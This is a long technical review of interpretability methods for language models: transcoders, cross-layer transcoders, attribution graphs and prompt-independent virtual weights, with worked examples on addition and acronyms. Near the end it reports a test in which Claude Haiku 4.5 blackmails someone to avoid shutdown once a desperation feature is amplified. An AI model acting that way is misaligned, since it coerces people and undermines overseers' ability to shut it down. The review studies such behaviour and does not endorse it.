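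Some of the failures came from misleading weights. A layer-20 feature in Gemma responds to forms of the word "all", but its strongest connections to the vocabulary are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. On the prompt "The team completed all", the word "all" contributed most, closely followed by a layer-18 feature for the same word. The per-prompt trace includes routes through attention heads, but a direct product of encoder and embedding omits them. The method still worked in this case because of its second step. The virtual weight from the layer-18 feature is extremely strong, and that feature's own token connections are correct.

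In other cases, the validation step discarded something real. One layer-3 feature responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and has a strong connection from a layer-2 feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". That connection looks like a sensible part of the mechanism, but WeightLens discards the words because they don't activate the layer-3 feature on their own. The only remaining token is "receptor", which does activate the feature but gives little idea of its main use.

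The middle layers of Gemma and Llama were hardest to interpret from weights. Most features in Gemma's layer 12 are active only in specific contexts, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues found no principled way to separate their meaningful connections from noise. Emphasizing connections between features that are often active together might help, but the results would then depend on the choice of text.

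For context-dependent features, the team built a second tool, CircuitLens. Unlike the first, it uses text. It traces a feature's activation back through attention heads and earlier features, hides the words that did not contribute, and groups the examples by the parts of the model that did. One layer-12 feature was active on words with no obvious common theme. Hiding the irrelevant words showed that its examples were references to things the text had already mentioned or marked as definite, for instance with "the" or "this".

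The grouping also shows that different sets of components can activate the same feature on different texts. Features in Gemma's layer 7 had an average of 4.5 groups. A complete list of a feature's incoming virtual weights would include the connections from all these components, but it would not show which ones occur together.

### Features or neurons?

Some researchers still use transcoders that each replace a single MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them to analyse Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 features per layer. Others have moved to the cross-layer transcoders of *Circuit Tracing*, whose features can write to several layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes transcoders as essential for analysing MLP layers, but two other 2026 papers give reasons to doubt that.

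The first questions whether circuits made of neurons are too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons had often used the entries of an MLP's output vector when they should have used the activations of its neurons. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, around 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the correct verb in phrases like "The parents are". The team tested this by replacing each remaining neuron's activation with its average.

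This weakens the claim that neuron circuits are intractably large, at least for a simple grammatical task. But the other half of the dilemma remains. Arora and colleagues calculate attributions by holding the nonlinearities at their values on each input, so the connections between neurons still vary from prompt to prompt.

The second challenge concerns what transcoders learn. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one MLP neuron. These "neuron features" are a minority of each dictionary but are active much more often than the rest. They account for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers and are much less common in early layers.

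The remaining features seem to have a weaker link to the model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two million-feature transcoders that differed only in their random start, about 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of those were neuron features. They also compared how the MLP and a transcoder in one layer of Gemma 3 4B respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and the other features together scored only about 0.05.

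This is a serious problem for circuit analysis. A virtual weight is the same on every input by construction, but it describes the transcoder, and it describes the language model only if the transcoder's features perform the same computation as the MLP. If training the transcoder a second time produces mostly different features, the virtual weights will also be different, even though the language model has not changed.

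Some of the evidence favours transcoders over neurons. Transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately, although a selection of the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, preserved the model's predictions better. Transcoders also separate some concepts that neurons mix together. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase it was supposed to detect in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", the transcoder recombined three active polysemantic neurons into features specific to that colour. The comparison of responses covers only small changes to the input, so it could miss ways in which the other features are accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the original model represents features like those for phrases and colours.

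## Cross-layer transcoders and graphs for single prompts (March 2025)

The circuits that Ge and colleagues traced through GPT-2 Small in 2024 left out everything their dictionaries failed to reconstruct. And when each layer has a separate transcoder, a concept that stays active through ten layers can show up as ten features in a row. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed both problems in *Circuit Tracing*. Their transcoder's features can write to many layers, and their graph includes the reconstruction errors alongside the features. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

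### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) stands in for all of a model's MLPs together. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual vector at layer l, the features at that layer have activations

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

and the reconstruction of the MLP output yₗ is

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ

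where the sum runs over every layer k up to and including l. JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a positive threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. A feature at layer 3 therefore has one activation, which depends only on the residual stream at layer 3, but a separate output vector for each layer from 3 onwards.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dₗᵢ‖ aₗᵢ)

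The first term penalises poor reconstruction at every layer. The second penalises feature activity. In it, dₗᵢ is all the output vectors of feature i at layer l, joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so doubling its input from 0.1 to 0.2 almost doubles the penalty, but doubling it from 3 to 6 changes almost nothing. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features, whereas the SAE penalty of 2023 kept growing with their strength. Because the penalty includes the length of dₗᵢ, training can't lower it by making activations smaller and output vectors longer.

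There is reason to expect the same content in many layers. In many models, the residual vector grows exponentially in length from layer to layer. Layer normalisation divides by that length, so anything an early layer wrote fades unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition, while a CLT can cover them all with one. This makes graphs easier to read, but the CLT then takes one step where the model may take several.

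The extra output vectors increase the computation needed for training. The research model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a CLT feature has nine output vectors on average, compared with one for a per-layer transcoder feature. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate 3,844 hours. They found that CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or better with the same amount of training computation, because CLTs needed fewer features.

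Their largest CLTs compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Haiku's CLT had three times as many features and used more of them on each token, but its error was still almost twice as large.

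### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction, while keeping the original attention layers, produces what the paper calls a replacement model. This is a demanding test of a dictionary because the features at each layer receive a residual stream that already contains the errors of all earlier layers, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model in 50% of cases. The test prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of texts, with books removed. The team used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial ones. The 50% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text, which contains many more predictable tokens. Agreement improved with the size of the CLT and was higher than for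 per-layer transcoders or for a version of the model that kept its own neurons but set weak activations to zero.

### An exact copy for one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The team therefore built a second version for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its activations, then made three changes to the replacement model:

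1. They fixed every attention pattern at its recorded value.
2. They fixed the number by which each layer normalisation divides.
3. At each layer and token position, they added the error yₗ − ŷₗ as a constant.

The result reproduces all of the original's activations and outputs on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing* calls it the "local replacement model", where "local" means that it applies to one prompt. The error terms guarantee an exact match even if the dictionary is useless, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

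Fixing attention and normalisation helps because it leaves the features' thresholds as the only nonlinear steps, as in Ge and colleagues' graphs.

### From features to a graph

The team then draws an attribution graph for the prompt. It has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature at each token position, and each likely next token. There is also an error node for each layer and position, which stands for the constant added there. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

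A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w adds up the strengths of all the linear paths from source to target. A path starts from any of the source's output vectors below the target's layer. From there it either continues along the residual stream at the same token or passes through an attention head to a later one. Each head multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's OV matrix. The strength of the path is the dot product of what arrives with the target's encoder vector.

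For example, suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 3 and reaches a feature on a later token through two heads. The first head attends to "Digital" with weight 0.6, and the dot product after applying its OV matrix is 0.5. The second attends with weight 0.2, and its dot product is −0.5. Then w is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the edge has a weight of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold, so the graph accounts for all of each feature's activity, including the part that comes from errors. Like earlier transcoder traces, the graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did.

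One backward pass through the model, of the kind used in training, computes all the edges into a single node, so the total amount of computation grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features and reports times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters.

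### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, the team takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Each edge is then a share of its target's input. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

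B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from feature X and 40% from feature Y, and X gets half of its own input from Y. The influence of Y on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, although its direct edge is the smaller of the two.

The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the likely next tokens and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of that influence. It then does the same for the remaining edges, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. Because the algorithm uses absolute values, two strong inputs that cancel each other out both count as influential.

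Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens rather than errors. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes counting more. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors.

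One example graph gives an idea of the trade-off. It explains how the 18-layer model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The published comparisons with per-layer transcoders also include figures for individual graphs, which are easy to mistake for averages. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, but the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

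Longer paths probably explain much of that gap. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path avoids them 64% of the time and a four-step path only 41% of the time. The averages over 260 prompts appear only as plots. They show that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method. Adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

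### How a model completes "DAG"

The paper's main worked example is a prompt about a fictional organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Because the organisation is fictional, the model can't have memorised the acronym and has to build it from the words in the name.

In the graph, three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for outputting its initial in the right position. These promote a group of features for "DAG", and the initials of "Digital" and "Analytics" also feed a group for answers that begin with "DA". Other features mark that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has its N. Direct edges from the words to the output represent effects that pass only through attention heads. The word "National" has almost no influence. The team suspects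 that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

This description simplifies the graph, because the researchers merged similar features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, three features respond to "Digital", each in a different context or with different capitalisation, but for this prompt it only matters that the word starts with D.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by intervening in the original model. They took one group of features at a time, reversed the sign of its activations, and measured the effect on other groups and on the output. Because a CLT feature writes to several layers, adding the change at each of them could count the same effect twice. The change at layer 3, for example, may partly result from the change at layer 2. To avoid this, the team calculated the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance,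 held them at those values, and let the model run normally after that range. They kept the attention patterns fixed throughout.

Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. The group for "DA" became weaker when the team suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicted. Suppressing the group for the letter A had little effect on the answer at first, but that group contained only one feature, compared with six for the letter D. Setting the feature to −5 times its original activation did affect the answer.

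These results are only partly independent of the graph. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is linear and uses the same weights as the graph, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm it. The effects on later features and the output are a better test. For each group, the team also chose the range of layers that most reduced the probability of the answer. The experiments therefore support the broad outline of the circuit but not the exact strength of its edges.

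When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph shows one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as it would if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The paths do seem to be separate, but the match between 98 and this explanation may be a coincidence.

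### Error nodes

An attribution graph represents what the CLT failed to reconstruct as error nodes, but can't show what produced them. These nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, because nothing in the replacement model computes them. They have edges to later nodes but no incoming edges.

Error nodes can hide the most interesting part of a graph. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. The model refused. The graph contains features related to refusal at the point where the answer starts, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node. It therefore shows that the model prepared to refuse, but not how it recognised the request as harmful. The CLT's training data contained few texts like this, so its reconstruction was probably poor. This is a serious weakness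 for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that people most want to understand.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the explanation depends on their being inactive. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the declining features were off, but the graph doesn't show them. The team found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". This method works if someone already has an idea of which comparison to make.

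The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does. In one case, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet. The team had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. They found such features in about half of the poems they investigated.

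### Why start with single prompts?

Ameisen and colleagues write that their work, including its per-prompt graphs, falls short of the field's "North Star", which they describe as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid".

Studying a single prompt makes the problem manageable. The 30 million features in Haiku's CLT form hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, but only about 235 features are active on a typical token. The team found that many of the strongest virtual weights in the full set link features with no apparent relation and may never affect the model's behaviour. Fixing the attention patterns also lets researchers study what the model does with the information that attention heads deliver before they explain why the heads delivered it.

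Each graph is limited to one run of the model. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations call the graphs "execution traces" in a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Open tools and replications

Anthropic did not release its CLTs, but other researchers could soon use the method on open models. Anthropic and Decode Research published the first tools, initially for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which computes graphs, displays them and runs interventions. It is also available on Neuronpedia, a website where people had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint review. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, independently wrote a library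 called Attribute.

The software needs trained transcoders for each model, and this is where coverage is uneven. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but trained CLTs only for the two smallest. The number of parameters in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's features need output vectors for all the layers after it. Together with their release, the list on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page gives the following coverage:

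| Model | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | No | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | No | Yes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Yes | No |

Training now requires less compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 chips. They compressed the stored activations from roughly 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ.

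The joint review compared designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. To improve a set of per-layer transcoders, contributors trained them to preserve GPT-2's predictions. This moved the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but, puzzlingly, lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. A dictionary can evidently get better at imitating a model's output without producing more complete graphs.

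In the best-known result from Haiku, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and activates features for Texas on the way to "Austin". A more direct route also leads from Dallas to the answer. Hanna and colleagues found Texas features in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. They set these features to −4 times their original activations and added features for California at 10 times their strength on a similar prompt about Oakland. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the top answer at 30%. Such strong changes show that the model can use features for a state as an intermediate step in choosing a capital, but they don't show how much its normal answer depends on that step.

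Others have since applied the method to multilingual and vision-language models. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of five languages. In their 12-layer models, the middle layers relied on features that the languages shared, even when the training text contained no English. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders to trace how a version of Gemma 3 processes images and text. Human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. Neuronpedia (2026) has added graphs from the OpenMOSS group that also trace attention.

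*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the company Goodfire, tests the method on a task whose mechanism had already been studied. It uses a CLT for GPT-2 Small with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 are active per token. The replacement model has a token accuracy of 59%. The task was to complete the sentence about a war's dates that Dunefsky and colleagues had also studied, this time with 1711 as the starting year. Earlier researchers had explained the model's answers in terms of neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

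The graph led to features that promote large numbers, as expected. To find out what these features do in general, the team ran the sentence with about a hundred different starting years. Two of the most influential features promoted much the same years whatever the starting year. One of them can promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14. The earlier neurons had adjusted to the starting year much more clearly. On the original prompt, all three features look like parts of a mechanism for comparing years, and only the other prompts showed that none of them compares years in general.

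## Connections that hold on every prompt (2025–2026)

Goodfire's team had to run many versions of one sentence to find out what a few features do in general. Doing this for every feature would be slow, and the chosen prompts might still leave out important ones. *Circuit Tracing* also examines the virtual weights between a CLT's features, because these don't depend on the prompt. If people could interpret those weights, they would have a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model, though not necessarily of the language model it imitates.

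### Three routes from one feature to another

A feature can affect a later one directly through the residual stream, when the later feature reads what the earlier one wrote at the same token. Its output can also pass through one or more attention heads before the later feature reads it. Or it can activate other features in between, which then affect the later one.

An attribution graph combines the residual and attention routes in a single edge and shows the third route as a path of several edges. The team based its prompt-independent weights on the residual route alone because the strength of the attention route depends on where the heads attend.

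Since a CLT feature has several output vectors, its virtual weight is slightly more complicated than that of a per-layer transcoder feature:

V = (Σ dₗ) · e

Here dₗ is the vector that the source adds to the MLP output of layer l, and e is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's own layer to the last layer before the target's. Suppose a layer-3 feature writes (1, 0) at layer 3, (0.5, 0.5) at layer 4 and (0.5, −0.5) at layer 5. A layer-6 feature receives the sum, (2, 0). If its encoder vector is (0.4, 0.9), the virtual weight is 0.8. A layer-4 feature with the same encoder vector would receive only (1, 0), so the weight would be 0.4.

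### The strongest weights of one feature

The team tried reading these weights for a layer-13 feature of the 18-layer model that promotes names of games. Some of its strongest connections make sense, such as those to other features that promote names of games. But it is also strongly connected to later features for Base64 text, calendar dates, car design and peptides. The team labelled nine of the 20 earlier features with the largest weights to it as "unclear". The others include features for economics, chemical compounds and definite articles.

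*Circuit Tracing* attributes such connections to interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. To find the connections that matter, the paper proposes either studying only the features that are active in a narrow domain or reweighting each connection by how often, and how strongly, its two features are active together.

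### Reweighting by co-activation

Let aₛ be the activation of the source and aₜ that of the target at the same token, and let E stand for an average over all tokens in a large body of text. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = V × E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)]

where 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 if it is not. This is the average contribution that the source makes through the residual stream, counting only tokens where the target is active. Dunefsky and colleagues had already calculated the same average for their transcoders.

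Weak activations are often polysemantic, so the team preferred a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They called it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the feature for names of games is active on four of them, with activations of 4, 4, 1 and 1. Three earlier features have positive virtual weights to it:

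| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Activation on the four tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | 0.3 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.012 | 0.48 |
| Economics | 0.9 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Chemical compounds | 1.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For board games, E[aₛaₜ] is (2 × 4 + 2 × 4)/100 = 0.16 and E[aₜ] is 10/100 = 0.1, so TWERA is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. The feature for chemical compounds has the largest virtual weight, but its ERA and TWERA are both zero because it is never active with the target. ERA ranks economics above board games, but TWERA reverses the order because the economics feature is active only where the target is weakly active.

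When the team ranked the real feature's connections by TWERA, the top later features included ones for sudoku, billiards, bingo, blackjack and Texas Hold'em. The earlier ones included board games, card games and explanations of rules. The list also contained layer-1 features for common tokens such as "of", "in", "at" and the comma. Some of these may be real inputs, since the name of a game often follows "a game of". But a feature for a common word is active alongside almost everything, which could raise its score even if its virtual weight is tiny.

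The team found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values. The score therefore changes which of the remaining connections look important, in addition to removing interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues make the related criticism that the results depend on the text used to calculate the averages. A rare but real connection will get a low score if the text contains few examples of it.

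Their own method, WeightLens, kept only outliers among the raw weights, and they observed that many of the strong connections also appeared in attribution graphs for relevant prompts. However, their cut-off for connections between features was three standard deviations, which would be lenient for a large CLT. If the weights were just normally distributed noise, about one in 740 would still be above the cut-off. A feature near the end of Haiku's CLT, with up to 30 million possible inputs, would then have about 40,000 connections from noise alone.

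### Addition on 10,000 prompts

The clearest success came from restricting the domain, without reweighting. The team gave the models all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, this reduced the number of features from 10 million to 2,931.

Addition has another advantage, which is that nobody has to guess what a feature responds to. The team plotted each feature's activity at the "=" token on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, one for each pair of numbers. Within this domain, the plot describes the feature's behaviour completely. Most of the important features fall into three groups:

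- **Add features** form horizontal or vertical stripes. They respond to one of the numbers, for example when it ends in 9 or is close to 57.
- **Lookup features** form isolated points or a regular grid of points. They respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.
- **Sum features** form diagonal lines. They respond to a property of the answer, for example that it ends in 5 or is about 92.

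There is a mathematical reason for having something between the add features and the sum features. Suppose that one feature received input p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, and that the total was above its threshold whenever the two numbers added up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which are not 5. Therefore, no single step can turn separate information about two numbers into a general sum feature. The argument also applies to the model's own neurons, but it shows only that some intermediate step is necessary, and the model's step need not resemble the CLT's lookup features.

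The virtual weights connect the groups in the expected order. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for 36 + 59 includes a lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Its virtual weights also connect it to sum features for answers ending in 15, 25 and other numbers with a final 5, which probably become active when other features supply the right magnitude. The add feature for a final 9 also feeds lookup features for 9 and 9 and for 0 and 9, and the sum feature for a final 5 also receives input from the lookup features for 8 and 7 and for 4 and 1. The graph for a single sum is therefore one part of a larger circuit, and the team found most of its connections interpretable.

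Researchers who studied neurons had earlier described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". The virtual weights show how those heuristics are connected. There is still no single procedure that carries digits the way people learn to at school, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

The result has limits even within arithmetic. Attention heads bring information about the two numbers to the "=" token, so the virtual weights leave out that part of the calculation. A feature for one exact pair of numbers would also be missing, because it would be active on only one or two prompts, below the cut-off of ten. The experiments *Circuit Tracing* reports for this circuit changed features on the prompt 36 + 59, so they test the larger map only where it overlaps with that prompt's graph.

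### Harmful requests

The team had partial success in a less tidy domain, harmful requests. Starting from a general feature for these requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they followed strong TWERA connections back to features for specific kinds of harm, such as backdoors in hacking, and forward to features for refusing. As a check, they drew attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts. They found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused and had strong global connections to each other.

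This suggested that the model may learn about many separate kinds of harm from general text, and that later training as an assistant may connect them to a general feature for harmful requests. Dictionaries trained only on general text contained very few refusal features, which fits this hypothesis but does not test the connections.

It is harder to be sure what these features do than it was for the addition features, because nobody can list every possible request and plot a feature's response to each one. Even with numbers, the team made mistakes when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For example, they thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a sum feature for a final 5, because of the text that tended to follow it. Features for different degrees of refusal are probably easier to confuse than features for numbers.

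Outside such cases, the team found global connections "rather difficult to understand". They blamed interference and the missing attention routes.

### Why inhibition disappears

Co-activation scores have a more basic flaw for connections with negative weights. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so both ERA and TWERA are zero.

For example, Haiku's features for familiar names suppress its features for declining a question. Suppose a declining feature receives an input of 4 by default, and a familiar name activates its own feature at a strength of 3. With a virtual weight of −2, the name contributes −6 and the declining feature stays off. The product of the two activations is always zero, so the connection's score is zero. With a weight of only −0.5, the name contributes −1.5, the declining feature stays active at 2.5, and the connection's score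 is negative. Selecting connections by score therefore keeps the weak connection and discards the strong one, even though the strong one determines whether the model answers.

More text wouldn't help, because if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together. Co-activation therefore can't distinguish their connection from a negative weight between two unrelated features. Restricting the domain is safer because it only requires each feature to be active on some of the chosen prompts, not both on the same prompt. This can keep strong negative weights, although some of them may still be interference.

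For single prompts, *Circuit Tracing* suggests removing active features and looking for inactive ones that then switch on. This would detect inhibition directly. But to build a global map this way, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on many prompts and would lose much of the advantage of reading weights.

### Predicting which features change an answer

A list of connections can be useful even if it is incomplete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary tests of whether TWERA helps predict a feature's effect on behaviour. They started with a prompt about the colour of grass, which activates two CLT features in the middle layers that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

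The features' strongest TWERA connections to later features explain the difference. The feature that affects the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connects to features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages. The researchers then asked the model for the hex value of green, and this time suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they had used the connections to predict a new result.

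They also compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Amplifying that one feature made the model blackmail, but amplifying the others did not.

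For a broader test, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be that feature, several times per group and with the candidates in different orders. On the scale below, 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

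| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The connections help modestly, but ten groups are a small sample. The researchers also chose features that looked alike by the usual descriptions, so those descriptions were bound to do badly. Since TWERA combines virtual weights with co-activation, part of the improvement could come from co-activation alone. To test this, Anthropic would need to give the model a list of later features that are often active alongside each candidate, chosen without using the weights.

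## Connections that do no useful work (2025–2026)

Anthropic's researchers blamed interference for links such as the one between peptides and names of games, but had no direct evidence. A poorly labelled feature can also make a sensible connection look absurd. The company's interpretability team has since tested the interference explanation in toy models, where the correct connections are known, and in a very small language model.

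### Three features in a plane

Misleading connections can arise even between perfect features. Suppose a residual stream with only two dimensions has to carry three features, and a later layer only needs to read each one back. An even arrangement is three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. If the layer reads each feature along that feature's own direction, the virtual weight from a feature to its own reader is 1. The virtual weight to either of the other readers is cos 120°, or −0.5:

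| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

These negative weights have no purpose and exist only because a plane can't contain three perpendicular directions, but anyone who saw only the weights would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two. Turning feature 1 by 30 degrees makes it perpendicular to feature 2, but its inner product with feature 3 then drops to about −0.87.

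Whether these weights cause errors depends on the data. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readers receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the result is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, each of their readers receives 0.5 when it should receive 1.

Chris Olah of Anthropic described the general case in Anthropic's notes from May 2023 and called it weight superposition. Let W*ₖₗ be the connection that a layer would ideally have from input feature l to output feature k, with xₗ and yₖ as their directions. If the layer's matrix is the sum of all the terms W*ₖₗ yₖxₗᵀ, the virtual weight from feature j to feature i is

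Vᵢⱼ = Σ W*ₖₗ (yᵢ·yₖ)(xₗ·xⱼ)

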